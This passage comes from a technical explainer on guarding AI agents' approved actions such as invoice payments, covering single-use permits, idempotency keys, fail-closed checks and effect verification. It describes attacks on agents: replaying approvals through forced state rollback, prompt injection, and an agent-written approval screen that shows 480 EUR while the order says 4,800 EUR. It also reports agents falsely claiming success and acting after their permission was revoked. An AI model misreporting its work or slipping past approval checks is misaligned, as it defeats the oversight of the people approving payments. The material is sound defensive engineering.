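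Agenra instead avoids the race with a lock that lets only one call run at a time and also covers issuing approvals. This works only within one running instance, because two instances would have separate locks.

### A crash after the approval is used up

The order of steps 7 and 8 prevents a second payment after a crash, but if the executor crashes between them, the approval is used up and the supplier isn't paid. The executor and the bank keep separate records, so the executor can't update both at the same instant. Das's draft recommends an "atomic" operation that verifies an action and releases it in one step. For a payment, that would require the bank to take part.

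Agenra accepts lost approvals as the price of single use. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues write Π for the set of permits that a reviewer has issued and U for those already spent. The rules are short:

| Event | Effect on the permits |
|---|---|
| a reviewer approves a call | adds a new permit to Π |
| the agent proposes a call with no matching permit in Π \ U | none, and the call doesn't run |
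| the policy denies or pauses a call that has a matching permit | none, and the call doesn't run |
| the policy allows the call | adds the permit to U, and then the tool runs |
| the tool fails | none, so the permit stays in U |

The exact-call theorem covers a single task that starts with both sets empty. Under the theorem, a protected call reaches a tool only if it has passed the policy and used up a permit that was issued earlier in the same task and matches its exact operation and arguments. Each permit allows at most one call, and a call still counts if its tool fails.

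The proof goes through each event in turn. New permits differ from old ones, a tool runs only after its permit enters U, and no event removes anything from U. The theorem assumes that every protected call goes through the monitor, that only trusted code issues permits, that stored values never change, and that calls run one at a time.

A tool call therefore uses up the permit even if it fails. If the bank's service is down at 10:07, the manager has to approve the payment again, even though the bank has done nothing. A tool can also report a failure after its action has taken effect, and returning the permit in that case would allow a second payment.

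A new approval may not be enough to retry a failed action, because Agenra counts failed attempts against its usage limits too. In the main example, the agent may email a report once, so if that attempt fails, the limit blocks a second one even with a new permit. When the researchers raised the limit to two, the system allowed a second approved email whether or not the first had arrived. For each limit, the designers of a payment system also have to choose between blocking retries after a failure and risking a duplicate payment.

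In Saha's protocol, the decision service stores its intention to allow an action before it answers the executor. The executor must then send exactly one report of the outcome, even if it timed out or decided not to act. A permit without a report counts as an unresolved intent. After a crash, the operator can find the payment that needs attention, instead of just a used approval with no explanation.

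An unresolved intent keeps its share of the budget reserved, because the money may already have been paid. A caller could therefore block a budget by collecting permits and never reporting back. To prevent this, the draft lets a permit have a deadline, after which the service records the expiry and releases the reservation. If the executor crashed after the bank paid, that release would free 480 EUR that the company has already spent. For payments, the service should check with the bank before it releases the reservation.

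A record made before the action runs also preserves who approved the action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for a content management system, describes a fault that let an approved change run even though the software had failed to store the approval.

### When the bank's reply gets lost

At 10:07 the executor sends the order, and after 30 seconds it has no reply. The bank may never have received the order, or it may have paid and its reply got lost. The order may also still be on its way.

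*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the bank's list of recent payments isn't enough to tell whether an order was lost if nobody knows how long an order can be in transit. Suppose the order is either lost for good or arrives after a delay δ, and a new payment takes time λ to appear in the list. Until δ + λ has passed, the executor sees a timeout and no payment in either case.

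Suppose the executor always completes a lost payment within some time T, which it can only do by sending the order again. If δ > T + λ, it also sends the order again in the second situation, because it can't tell the two situations apart. The original order then arrives as well, and the supplier is paid twice. The proof covers any program that bases its decision only on what it observes, so a more intelligent executor would have the same problem.

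The solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the executor sends with the order. The bank carries out at most one order per key and answers any repeat with the original result. In the pseudocode, the key is the approval's identifier, approval-731. After a timeout or a crash, the executor finds the unfinished payment in its records and resends the order with the same key until it gets an answer.

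Li measured the effect using language models instead of a fixed program. Nine models performed business tasks with simulated services in 25,930 runs, while the test system delayed, lost or repeated their requests. When only the reply was missing, the six most capable models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still in transit, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

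In another test, the network delivered a request twice without any error, and these models caused duplicates in 74% of runs. After a success message, nothing prompts the model to check for duplicates, so the first attempt must already include the key.

In a comparison of four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every service that needed keys accepted them. When models reused the original key after a delayed request, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining failures came from first attempts without a key. In two cases, the model invented a new key for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates. An executor that always takes the key from the approval can't omit the key or invent a new one.

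When a bank or service doesn't support keys, the executor can wait until the original order must have arrived or failed before checking. In Li's tests, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs. If a payment's delay has no known limit, it is better for a person to settle it with the bank.

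In step 9, the executor should record the bank's payment number and the result the bank returned. The agent's account of the outcome is not a reliable substitute, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Restoring an older state

All of this relies on the record of used approvals. If that record returns to an earlier state, a used approval becomes usable again.

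In their audit of agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues repeated an approved call, tried its approval on a different call, and restored the saved run to an earlier point before continuing it. After the restoration, an approved call ran a second time in the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. These runtimes track the approval as part of the run, so restoring the run also restores the unused approval. The approval has no expiry or single-use value of its own that could reveal the repetition.

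The approval gates in CrewAI and AutoGen passed because they require new human approval for every call. The OpenAI SDK rejected changed arguments, but after a restore it ran the unchanged call twice.

An attacker can cause such a restoration on purpose. Wu, Li and colleagues built an invoice workflow in LangGraph that saved its state after the approval, then made the payment and fetched a receipt from an attacker-controlled server in a single step. The attacker could make that step fail after the payment, which sent the workflow back to the saved state, where the payment was approved but not yet made. The workflow then paid again under the same approval.

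A bank's duplicate detection may not help if the agent chooses the reference number. In ten trials, Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point before a bank transfer. Each time, the model generated a new reference and the simulated bank accepted a second transfer. Ten trials without a restoration produced no duplicates. A reference taken from the approval's identifier would have stayed the same after the restoration.

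They also tried to reuse a single-use approval token after restoring the agent. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it in both attempts, while a service that kept its own record of used tokens rejected every attempt. Two attempts are few, but the result follows from the design, because a signature stays valid after the token is used, and restoring the agent doesn't affect a record that the executor keeps outside the agent's reach.

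Restoring the executor's database from a backup can also make a used token valid again. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported fault in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a snapshot. Suppose the payment database fails at 10:09 and an administrator restores the copy from 10:05. The restored copy has no record that the executor used approval-731 at 10:07, so the token is valid for another six minutes.

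The simplest precaution is to refuse every approval issued before the restoration, although managers will then have to approve some actions again. The executor needs to store the time of the restoration where the backup won't overwrite it. The company can also keep the list of used approvals in a separate system that administrators never roll back. The bank's record of idempotency keys also gives some protection because it still contains approval-731, but only for as long as the bank keeps its keys.

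## Refusing when the hashes differ or cannot be computed

At 10:07 the executor may not have two digests to compare, because the token might contain no hash or the order might be unreadable. The database of used approvals also might not respond. A program fails closed if it refuses an action whenever a check fails or doesn't finish, and fails open if it lets the action run anyway.

A developer can write a check that fails open without noticing. Both of these functions refuse the altered payment of 4,800.00 EUR:

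```
pay_unless_changed(order, token):
    if token.hash exists and token.hash != digest(order): refuse
    otherwise: bank.pay(order)

pay_if_matching(order, token):
    if token.hash exists and token.hash == digest(order): bank.pay(order)
    otherwise: refuse
```

They differ when the token has no hash. `pay_unless_changed` skips the comparison and pays, while `pay_if_matching` refuses.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended the second pattern in 1975, in the same list of design principles as complete mediation. They called it fail-safe defaults and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. *Friday Star Wars*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes their explanation that the system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it permits access. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that starting from a list of reasons to refuse encouraged the wrong way of thinking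 about secure design.

The default matters most when an attacker can cause errors on purpose. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design record for a policy engine that checks agents' actions, considers an attacker who sends malformed fields or exhausts the system's resources. If errors let actions through, that attacker can bypass every rule. The engine therefore denies an action after any unexpected error, such as a timeout or an invalid search pattern, and no setting changes this.

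Microsoft accepts that a configuration mistake will block legitimate actions. Somebody will notice and fix it, whereas a mistake that lets actions through can stay hidden for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observed that normal use doesn't reveal flaws that open an unwanted route, because people doing ordinary work don't try improper routes.

### Mismatches and undetermined results

The executor may release the payment only if the hashes match. A mismatch and a comparison that gives no result need different fixes.

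A mismatch means that the order's digest differs from the approved one. The agent has to submit the approved order, or the manager has to approve the new one, and somebody may need to find out why the order changed. After an undetermined result, the order may still be exactly what the manager approved, so approving it again won't help. An engineer has to restore the missing key or the database, and the executor can then repeat the check under the same approval if it is still valid.

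If the system reports both a hash mismatch and a failure to compute the hash as "denied", people will try the wrong fix. A manager may repeatedly approve the payment while the database is down, or an engineer may restart a healthy database while somebody is tampering with payments.

Saha's draft protocol distinguishes denials from technical failures. If the decision service can't parse a request, it must return a denial with the reason "malformed" rather than crash or return a technical error, because every executor would then have to interpret the error for itself. If the service's own policy store or budget records are unavailable, however, it shouldn't report a routine denial, since that would make a defect look like a decision. Over HTTP, a denial has the status code for success because the evaluation worked. Error codes are reserved for protocol and infrastructure failures.

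Here is how an executor could handle eight cases for the invoice payment. It sends nothing to the bank in any of them.

| Case | The action | The approval | Message to the agent | Message to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed argument | refused | unused, and still valid for the original order until 10:15 | the order differs from the approved one | both manifests with the changed fields marked, and an alert |
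| no hash in the token | refused | worthless, because it names no exact action | this payment needs a new approval | which service issued the token |
| unknown tool or schema | refused until someone registers it | unused, but probably out of date once the schema exists | the executor doesn't know this tool | the tool's name and who requested it |
| unreadable manifest | refused | unused | the executor can't read the order | the original bytes, kept for inspection |
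| unsupported canonicalization version | on hold | unused until it expires | the executor doesn't support this version | the version in the token and the supported ones |
| missing verification key | on hold | unverified, so it permits nothing yet | approvals are temporarily unavailable | the identifier of the missing key |
| unreachable consumption store | on hold | uncertain, because the store may have recorded a use before the connection failed | try again later | an urgent alert that payments have stopped |
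| expired approval | refused | void | this payment needs a new approval | a routine log entry |

If the store marks approval-731 as used but its reply is lost, the executor will later find a used approval for a payment it never sent. A new approval is then safe, provided the executor's own records show that no order went to the bank.

Systems handle unknown tools differently. AegisAgent denies any tool that isn't in its registry, including a registered tool whose name is spelled differently. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built accepts tools without a schema, but always asks a person about them and flags them on the approval card. This makes new tools easier to try, but the approver has to judge arguments that the gateway can't interpret.

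An executor may also recognize an action but not a condition attached to its permission. Saha's draft calls such a condition an obligation. In one example, the executor must run the action inside an isolated environment. An executor that doesn't recognize an obligation's type must not act and must report "not_attempted" with the name of that type.

This departs from the draft's usual rule, under which older programs ignore new message fields so that they can still read newer messages. Ignoring an unknown obligation would remove a restriction someone relied on. Saha wants policy authors to be able to assume that executors either carried out each obligation or visibly refused. A new obligation can therefore stop every older executor until somebody updates it.

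The agent needs enough information to respond sensibly to a refusal, but not the details of a database fault. AegisAgent keeps the text of database errors in its server logs and doesn't return it to the client. UT Austin's slides recommend that a blocked action produce a small packet with the reason, the state the program observed, and a proposed next action, which the program prepares but doesn't execute.

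For the altered payment, the packet could contain a new approval request for 4,800.00 EUR. This is useful if the supplier corrected the invoice. It also puts a tampered payment in front of the manager again, so the screen should show the earlier approval of 480.00 EUR and mark the amount as changed.

### TYPO3's single comparison

TYPO3's design record of 9 August 2026 shows how a correct comparison can fail because of where and when it runs. In this system, an agent proposes a set of tool calls, called a turn, and pauses while an operator approves or denies the whole turn.

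Operators could send decisions through two interfaces, the approval inbox and the Tool Playground. The approval inbox compared the digest of the turn on the operator's screen with the digest of the stored turn. The Tool Playground had no digest to compare, so it could send an approval for a turn it had never displayed.

The inbox made its comparison too early. To prevent two requests from continuing the same run at once, a request first has to claim the run in the database. The inbox compared the digests before the claim, which left time for the turn to change. With invoices, it could happen like this:

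1. Managers A and B both have the payment of 480.00 EUR on their screens.
2. B clicks to approve. The inbox reads the stored turn, and the digests match.
3. A's approval claims the run before B's does. The agent pays the 480.00 EUR, continues, and pauses again on a payment of 900.00 EUR to another supplier.
4. B's request now claims the run, and the agent pays 900.00 EUR that neither manager has approved.

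In the new design, both interfaces only pass on the digest of the turn they displayed. A component called the coordinator claims the run, reloads the stored turn and compares the digests. In the example, it finds the payment of 900.00 EUR, whose digest doesn't match the one from B's screen, and refuses. It then releases the run to wait for a decision, so B can review the new payment.

The coordinator refuses a decision without a digest, just as it refuses one with the wrong digest, because in both cases it cannot determine which turn the operator reviewed. The digest is an optional argument in the code, so older programs still compile against the new version, but the coordinator rejects an empty digest at runtime.

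One small service computes the digest for both display and verification, because with two implementations, a change to one could make the comparison meaningless. The digest covers only the pending tool calls. The conversation and the run's counters change every round, so including them would soon make every digest out of date.

#### Two readings of the stored run

The coordinator reads the stored run before and after claiming it. If it can't decode the run on the first read, it refuses without claiming the run. The damaged data stays in place, so an operator can inspect and perhaps repair it.

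If the coordinator finds that the data is unreadable only after the claim, it has to end the run, because it can't write an unreadable state back. Ending the run also deletes the saved state, so if the coordinator read the data only after the claim, a single click on "approve" would destroy the evidence of an ordinary data fault. The coordinator also reads the data before the claim to avoid this, but it still needs the later reading to prevent the race between A and B.

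A release can also fail, in which case the coordinator ends the run. Otherwise, the run would stay marked as active with no program working on it, and it would not appear in the inbox or be found by the cleanup process.

#### Why denials and read-only turns are exempt

After the digest comparison, a second gate handles the missing approval records described earlier. If the system can't store an approval record, it refuses to execute a turn that declares a write (a change to data). It treats unknown tools and calls too damaged to decode as writes.

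Read-only turns are exempt from this second gate because they change nothing, and refusing one would leave a harmless run stuck until the audit storage recovered. The lost record is still a gap in the audit trail, and the system logs the failure.

Denials are exempt for a different reason. The gate exists to prevent changes that nobody can trace to an approver, and a denial executes nothing. If the system rejected a manager's "no" because it couldn't store the decision, the payment would remain pending and somebody else could still approve it. A denial must still pass the digest comparison, because a manager who rejects a payment shown on an old screen hasn't decided about the one now waiting.

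The exemption for denials is sound in any system that uses approvals. The exemption for reads needs more care with agents, because a read can bring confidential data into the model's context and a later action can send it elsewhere. A company could classify payroll access as a write under this rule. The rule also depends on tools being declared correctly, since a tool that changes data but is declared read-only would be exempt.

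The playground refuses with status code 409 (conflict) when the digest is missing or wrong, and with 503 (service unavailable) when the system can't store the approval. Both responses include a message that the run is still waiting for a decision.

### AegisAgent's refusal rules

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* covers a wider range of failures and names the automated tests for many of them. Most failures block one call, but the gateway doesn't start if it can't parse its policy file or if its database has a newer format than the program supports. Starting anyway would mean making decisions under unknown rules or risking damage to the data.

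Like TYPO3, AegisAgent lets some reads continue during a fault, but not in all the same cases. If its queue for security events is full, it denies high-risk actions and anything that changes data, but evaluates low-risk reads as usual. If it can't write the decision itself to the database, it denies reads too, whereas TYPO3 lets a read-only turn continue when it can't store the operator's decision. The AegisAgent gateway then reports itself as unhealthy so that new requests go to another copy.

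An agent that an operator has frozen can't read either, because the operator suspects it of misbehaving and continued reading might be part of the misbehaviour.

When a digest doesn't match, AegisAgent blocks the action and records a tampering attempt. According to the guide's list of tests, it does the same when someone tries to approve an expired request. A manager who clicks too late, at 10:16, would be logged the same way as an attacker, so whoever monitors these records needs to distinguish late clicks from altered payments.

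AegisAgent can also receive approvals through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The gateway rejects these messages if the company hasn't configured the secret that authenticates them. The guide explains that a message that hasn't been checked shouldn't be treated as verified.

Refusal is weakest when the gateway is unreachable. The SDK catches the network error and generates a denial itself, which stops an honest runtime, but a compromised agent can ignore that denial just as it can ignore the SDK's hash comparison. The agent still can't pay as long as only the gateway has the bank credential, because losing the connection to the gateway cuts off its only route to the bank.

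AegisAgent's developers decided against letting actions run during an outage and sending an alert, because an attacker could cause an outage, or wait for one, and then act unchecked. They also decided against allowing all tools by default except those on a ban list, because this would allow any tool that nobody had registered.

Their design record acknowledges that a network fault now blocks important work, so timeouts and retries need more attention than in ordinary software. Developers also have to apply the rule again whenever they add a feature that can be in an unknown state, because nothing in the code applies it automatically.

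### False mismatches

A mismatch proves that two strings of bytes differ. It doesn't prove that anybody changed the payment.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit illustrates the problem because its approval design is otherwise strict. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, it refused altered actions and accepted each approval only once. Where the rules required a person's approval, a language model's advice could not replace it.

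Three of the five sample values would hash differently in another language because of how the toolkit writes floating-point numbers before hashing them. Python writes 480.0 and 1e-05 where RFC 8785 requires 480 and 0.00001, but 4.5 is the same in both. If the approval service used the Python form and the executor followed RFC 8785, a payment of 4.5 would succeed, but an unchanged payment of 480.0 would fail.

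A new approval can't solve this, because both programs would compute the same conflicting digests again. The manager would see the same payment request again after every approval and might stop reading the requests. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway merges identical retries into one pending request, which limits the number of prompts but doesn't fix the difference between the two programs.

An operator can diagnose a mismatch if both sides log the canonical bytes as well as the digests. If the logs differ only in that one contains `480.0` and the other `480`, the cause is a software fault and the case should go to an engineer.

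Refusing and correcting the software is safer than letting the executor make this diagnosis itself and pay when the difference looks harmless. An executor that made the diagnosis would need rules for which differences are harmless, and a hostile agent could look for a mistake in those rules.

Testing can catch most such differences before they affect anyone. AegisAgent has separate implementations of its canonical form in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. According to AegisAgent's *0003 aegis jcs 1 canonicalization*, automated tests run all four on a shared set of examples and require identical bytes. The scheme rejects values such as infinity, which different languages might write differently. The tests cover only the examples in the set, so the set should include the unusual numbers and names that real invoices contain.

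It also helps to include the scheme's version name in the token. An executor that doesn't support that version can then report that it is unsupported. Without the name, the executor would apply its own version, get a different digest and wrongly report tampering.

### What refusal costs

A fault in a mandatory check can stop every request that must pass it. Google Cloud had a major outage on 12 June 2025 because of a fault in Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google Cloud services for authorization, policy and quota. Ventrata, a company whose checkout and payment processing the outage disrupted, reproduced Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

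On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks, but the code didn't handle errors properly. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read those fields. Many requests to Google's services then failed.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and, within 40 minutes, finished turning off that part of the program with a switch they had built in advance. In some larger regions, the restarting programs all contacted the same database and overloaded it. Full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the wider effects lasted until after 6 pm Pacific time, more than seven hours after the outage began.

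Google then promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests if a check fails. This is evidence against failing closed everywhere. But the new check concerned quotas, which limit how much a customer uses. Some customers may exceed their limits if that check is off for an hour, whereas an agent can pay 4,800.00 EUR to anyone if the approval check is off for that long. Google doesn't say in its report whether requests would also go through when Service Control can't check their authorization, and it doesn't estimate the harm from failing open.

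The program crashed; nobody at Google had chosen to make it fail closed in this case. Google also promised to distribute new data gradually and to keep new code off until somebody enables it. Both measures would make such a crash less likely or less widespread without letting unchecked requests through. Google's promise of better error handling, however, includes failing open where necessary.

Approvals can expire during an outage. The manager's approval is valid for only 15 minutes, so after a 40-minute outage the manager has to approve the payment again. The executor shouldn't extend the deadline itself, because the manager approved the payment only until 10:15. A company that expects such outages can set longer deadlines for payments that are unlikely to go out of date.

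During an outage, the executor can safely repeat its checks because it has sent nothing to the bank. It should wait longer before each retry, with some random variation in the delay. Otherwise, a recovering database may fail again under the load, as Google's did. After the executor has sent the order, Saha's draft forbids sending it again unless the executor can establish that the earlier attempt had no effect. If it can't, the draft leaves the case to the target system or an operator.

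Delaying some actions causes damage. A supplier can usually wait a few hours for 480 EUR, but an agent that manages a cooling system or locks stolen accounts may not have that long. NIST's glossary entry *fail secure* defines the term as stopping in a way that keeps the system secure, though the failure might still damage something. A US government security control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, therefore calls for organizations to decide in advance what state a system should fail into, partly to prevent injury to people and destruction of property.

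After a refusal, the safe state for a payment is usually that nothing is sent. For a cooling system, it might be to keep cooling at the last safe setting. Refusing the agent's new command is right in both cases, but the cooling system also needs a setting to run at in the meantime.

### Fallbacks, overrides and stop commands

A safe fallback is an action that somebody has approved in advance for use when the normal check isn't available. Saha's draft has a mode for this called `fail_static`. If the executor can't reach the decision service, it may perform only actions that appear on a locally stored list. These actions must be reads or reversible, and none may need a budget, an approval or an obligation. The executor saves its records and delivers them when the connection returns.

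In this mode the invoice agent could still read invoices and prepare a draft payment, but it couldn't pay. The draft protocol also permits a `fail_open` mode, but it can't be the default, and the operator should have to name it in the configuration. Microsoft refuses to offer such a setting, which is the better choice for actions that need approval, because someone under pressure during an outage might switch it on and forget to switch it off.

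A fallback has to work without the component that has failed. If the database of used approvals is down, the executor can't count how often it has used the fallback, so the fallback should be harmless when repeated. For example, it should be "set the cooling to level 3" rather than "raise the cooling by one level", which would increase the cooling each time.

When no fallback is good enough, a person can use an emergency override. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but doesn't let outsiders in. According to UT Austin's slides, using such an override should require stronger proof of identity, logging and a later review. The slides also rule out treating an unavailable operator as permission, so a manager's silence can't trigger an override.

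An override for the invoice system could work as follows.

1. Two managers sign the exact payment with keys that the agent can't reach.
2. The executor computes the digest as usual and skips only the check it can't complete, such as the lookup of used approvals.
3. It writes the override to a separate log before it pays.
4. It sends the original approval's identifier to the bank as the idempotency key, so that the bank can recognize a duplicate.
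5. The security team reviews the payment the next day.

The override is only for undetermined results. A mismatch doesn't need one, because a manager who wants to pay 4,800.00 EUR can approve that amount in the normal way. The company should build and practise the override beforehand, since Google's engineers needed 40 minutes even with an existing switch.

It should be easier to stop an agent than to start one. In Saha's draft, the decision service checks the global stop, or kill switch, before it looks up any policy, and no policy can override it. If somebody stops the system at 10:05, the service denies the payment at 10:07 even though the manager has approved it. The person who stops the system doesn't need anyone's approval, but must be authenticated in an administrator role, separate from the role that requests decisions. Otherwise anyone who could reach the switch could halt the company's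 payments.

A stop command prevents only actions that haven't started. It doesn't recall a payment that has reached the bank, and stopping an agent halfway through a longer task may leave the work in an inconsistent state. Reversing what the agent has done requires further actions. In Saha's draft, these go through all the usual checks, because a refund of 480 EUR, for example, is itself a payment that an agent could send to the wrong account.

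## What a matching hash does not establish

Suppose that at 10:07 the executor reads the order for 480.00 EUR, computes the digest a41f…, finds it in a valid, unused token, and pays. The match shows that the manifest about to run has the same value in every field as the one in the approval record.

The payment could still be wrong even if the two digests match. Running the order might do more than the manifest describes, or the manager might have seen something other than the manifest. The manager might also have judged badly, or the executor might not do what it reports.

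### Approved commands with unapproved effects

A payment order names most of what matters about the payment. A shell command names much less, because its effect also depends on the files and programs already on the machine. In September 2026, Wang therefore separated two ways in which an approval can fail. Let *c* be the call that the agent makes and σ the state of the machine at that moment, including its installed programs and scripts. E(c, σ) is the set of effects that *c* then has, and Perm(c) is the set of effects that the text of the approval permits. An approval fails if the runtime lets *c* run without asking again and one of these is true:

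- *c* is not a call that the approval covers.
- The approval covers *c*, but E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm(c), meaning that at least one effect goes beyond what the approval permits.

Comparing hashes can detect a call that falls outside its approval, but not an approved call with excessive effects, because in that case the manifest hasn't changed.

In Wang's example, a developer approves `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves changes to a project's history. Before each commit, git runs a script called a hook, which in this project adds every changed file to the commit. As a result, in 9 of 20 test runs the commit included edits to a file of rough notes that the developer had not meant to save. Eight of those runs used the exact command the developer had approved, so a hash of the command would have matched.

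In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit, for example one that named only the file it had worked on. Claude Code blocked the narrower command because it differed from the approved text, even though it was safer than the broader command that exact matching allowed.

Wang then tested the Approval Token prototype by passing each tool call from 118 recorded runs through its verifier. Wang counted a failure if the verifier would still allow a call that had produced the unwanted effect. The model's behaviour stayed the same, so only the verifier could change the result.

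| What went wrong | Share of runs without the token | Share with the token |
|---|---|---|
| a subagent, started by the main agent, used the main agent's approval | 0.947 | 0 |
| a later session used an approval from an earlier one | 1.00 | 0 |
| an approved test command read a file outside the approval's scope | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| an approved commit included extra changes | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| the description of a command left out the file it touched | 0.10 | 0.10 |
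| the agent used a different tool from the approved one | 0 | 0 |

The token records which agent and session an approval belongs to, so the verifier could reject calls from a subagent or a later session. It couldn't stop the test command or most of the commits, because every recorded field matched the approval and the unwanted effect came from another process that the command started. The drop from 0.45 to 0.40 comes from a single run in which the agent added a harmless second command to the approved one. An approval hash over the exact command would also miss unwanted effects from processes that the command starts.

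The rates come from 19 or 20 runs per class on one product, Claude Code, with one model. Wang had also set up the hooks and other conditions that made the failures possible, so the rates don't predict how often they happen elsewhere. The earlier session was synthetic. Claude Code's saved rules contain no session identifier, so Wang supplied one. The test shows that the verifier rejects a wrong identifier, but it didn't involve a real approval from another day.

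The prototype also blocked the attempt in all six live runs with subagents and later sessions. None of those agents finished its task, and Wang didn't test whether the token can allow legitimate delegation. The explanation for the commits and test commands doesn't depend on the sample size, because a verifier that checks only recorded fields can't detect differences in anything else.

Released products have had the same problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about approvals that led to lasting effects outside their scope. In 12 of them, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, so the problem could occur without anything changing after the approval. In the other five, the facts behind the approval changed before the action ran. The study included only advisories with an effect outside the approval,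 so the count doesn't show how common such flaws are.

According to Wang, refusing an action if the machine's state has changed since approval would have caught none of the measured cases, because the hooks and scripts were in place before the approval. To catch them, somebody would have had to find out what the command would do before approving it.

### Observing the effects first

One way to find out is to run the command in an environment that can return to its earlier state. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this for coding agents:

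1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It produces a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of stored passwords.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task. Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

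The command runs only once, so the effects the model judged are the ones that remain. A command can have the same hash in two projects but different effects. For example, `make clean` can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because a file in the project determines what the command does.

Each of 102 test tasks involved a tool that had a harmless name but destroyed a protected file when run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions and still allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks.

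The container added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as it did without the report. If a manager decided instead, the system would have to hold the unfinished result much longer, and other work on the same files might conflict with it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper. A program could detect the container and behave well there, or delay the harm. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it can't try out a bank transfer.

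Databases offer another way, because they can make a change provisionally before saving it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use this in a system called EffectMatch. In their example, the application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The database also has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, and this trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch compares the approved changes A with the actual changes E before the database saves anything:

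A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

The sets differ, so EffectMatch cancels both changes. It also refuses if it can't establish that it has observed every change.

On three database tasks, the researchers introduced faults that produced 27 wrong results. Ordinary execution saved all 27, while EffectMatch saved none and still completed every correct run. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results. Because the researchers chose the faults, these results show that the comparison works on known kinds of fault.

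EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds in local simulations, which made these very short operations 4.35 times as long. In a database test, checking that no change could escape observation raised the time from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. EffectMatch also locks the affected tables until it finishes, and someone must specify the approved changes in advance. If a remote service can't hold a change provisionally, EffectMatch can only detect the difference afterwards and stop the steps that depend on it. The company could use EffectMatch to protect its own invoice records, but not the bank transfer.

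### Putting the environment in the manifest

When nobody can try an action first, the manifest can include more of what the action's effect depends on, such as the program that a command runs. In another 20 runs by Wang, the user had approved a command for reading files, but the machine found a different program under the same name, and that program changed a file every time. In one run, the model declined to use a reading permission to write anything, but the program had already written to the file.

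To prevent this, the manifest can contain a digest of the program itself, and the executor can refuse to run any other version. Wang didn't test this remedy. It fails if the wrong program is already on the machine when the user approves the command, because the manifest will then contain the wrong program's digest. The approval service therefore also needs to check the digest against a list of reviewed programs.

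A digest of the git executable wouldn't cover the hook in the commit example, because the hook is a separate file. Designers can instead tie the approval to the digest of a complete container, including the project's scripts and settings. Every security update to the container then changes the digest and voids outstanding approvals, so this approach works better when the wait between approval and execution is short.

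Some of what an action depends on is outside the machine. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten browser agents on web pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket for no more than 600 dollars, and the price rose from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent had read it. Each of the ten agents acted on outdated information under at least one of the study's three kinds of change.

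For the invoice, the manifest could include the version number of the supplier's record. If somebody edits the record at 10:03, the version changes from 12 to 13. The executor looks up the current version when it builds the manifest, gets a different digest and blocks the payment. The version number should change only when a field that affects the payment changes, because otherwise a new telephone number for the supplier would void the approval.

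The record could still change between the lookup and the payment. Jiang and colleagues found this gap in their own defence, which checks for page changes just before the agent clicks. It leaves roughly a tenth of a second in which a change can go unnoticed. It can also stop an action because of an unrelated change elsewhere on the page. A database can close the gap by checking the version and making the change in one operation, but a web page or a bank usually can't check the company's own records as part of the same operation.

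The authority behind an approval can also change. Santos-Grueiro revoked a customer's permission late in a simulated retail task. Without protection, agents based on four models each made the forbidden changes in all three of their runs, and they got full marks under the benchmark's official scoring. Checking current permissions immediately before the action blocked every such change.

### What the manager saw

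The approval hash covers the manifest, not the text the manager reads on screen. If the agent writes that text, it can describe a payment of 480.00 EUR while the manifest specifies 4,800.00. The manager then approves hash 9c07…, and at 10:07 the executor finds a match and pays the larger amount.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the text matters. They ran 27,108 scripted trials in which an attacker controlled the agent. The trials covered 28 attack variants and nine approval designs built into the same gateway. They also replayed 609 pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, each consisting of a user's task and a malicious instruction. Mock services recorded what happened, so the results didn't rely on the agent's account.

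The approvers in these trials were programs. One compared the whole approval card with the user's task. Another checked only the prominent fields and missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed. A third treated the agent's text as true whenever the card included any.

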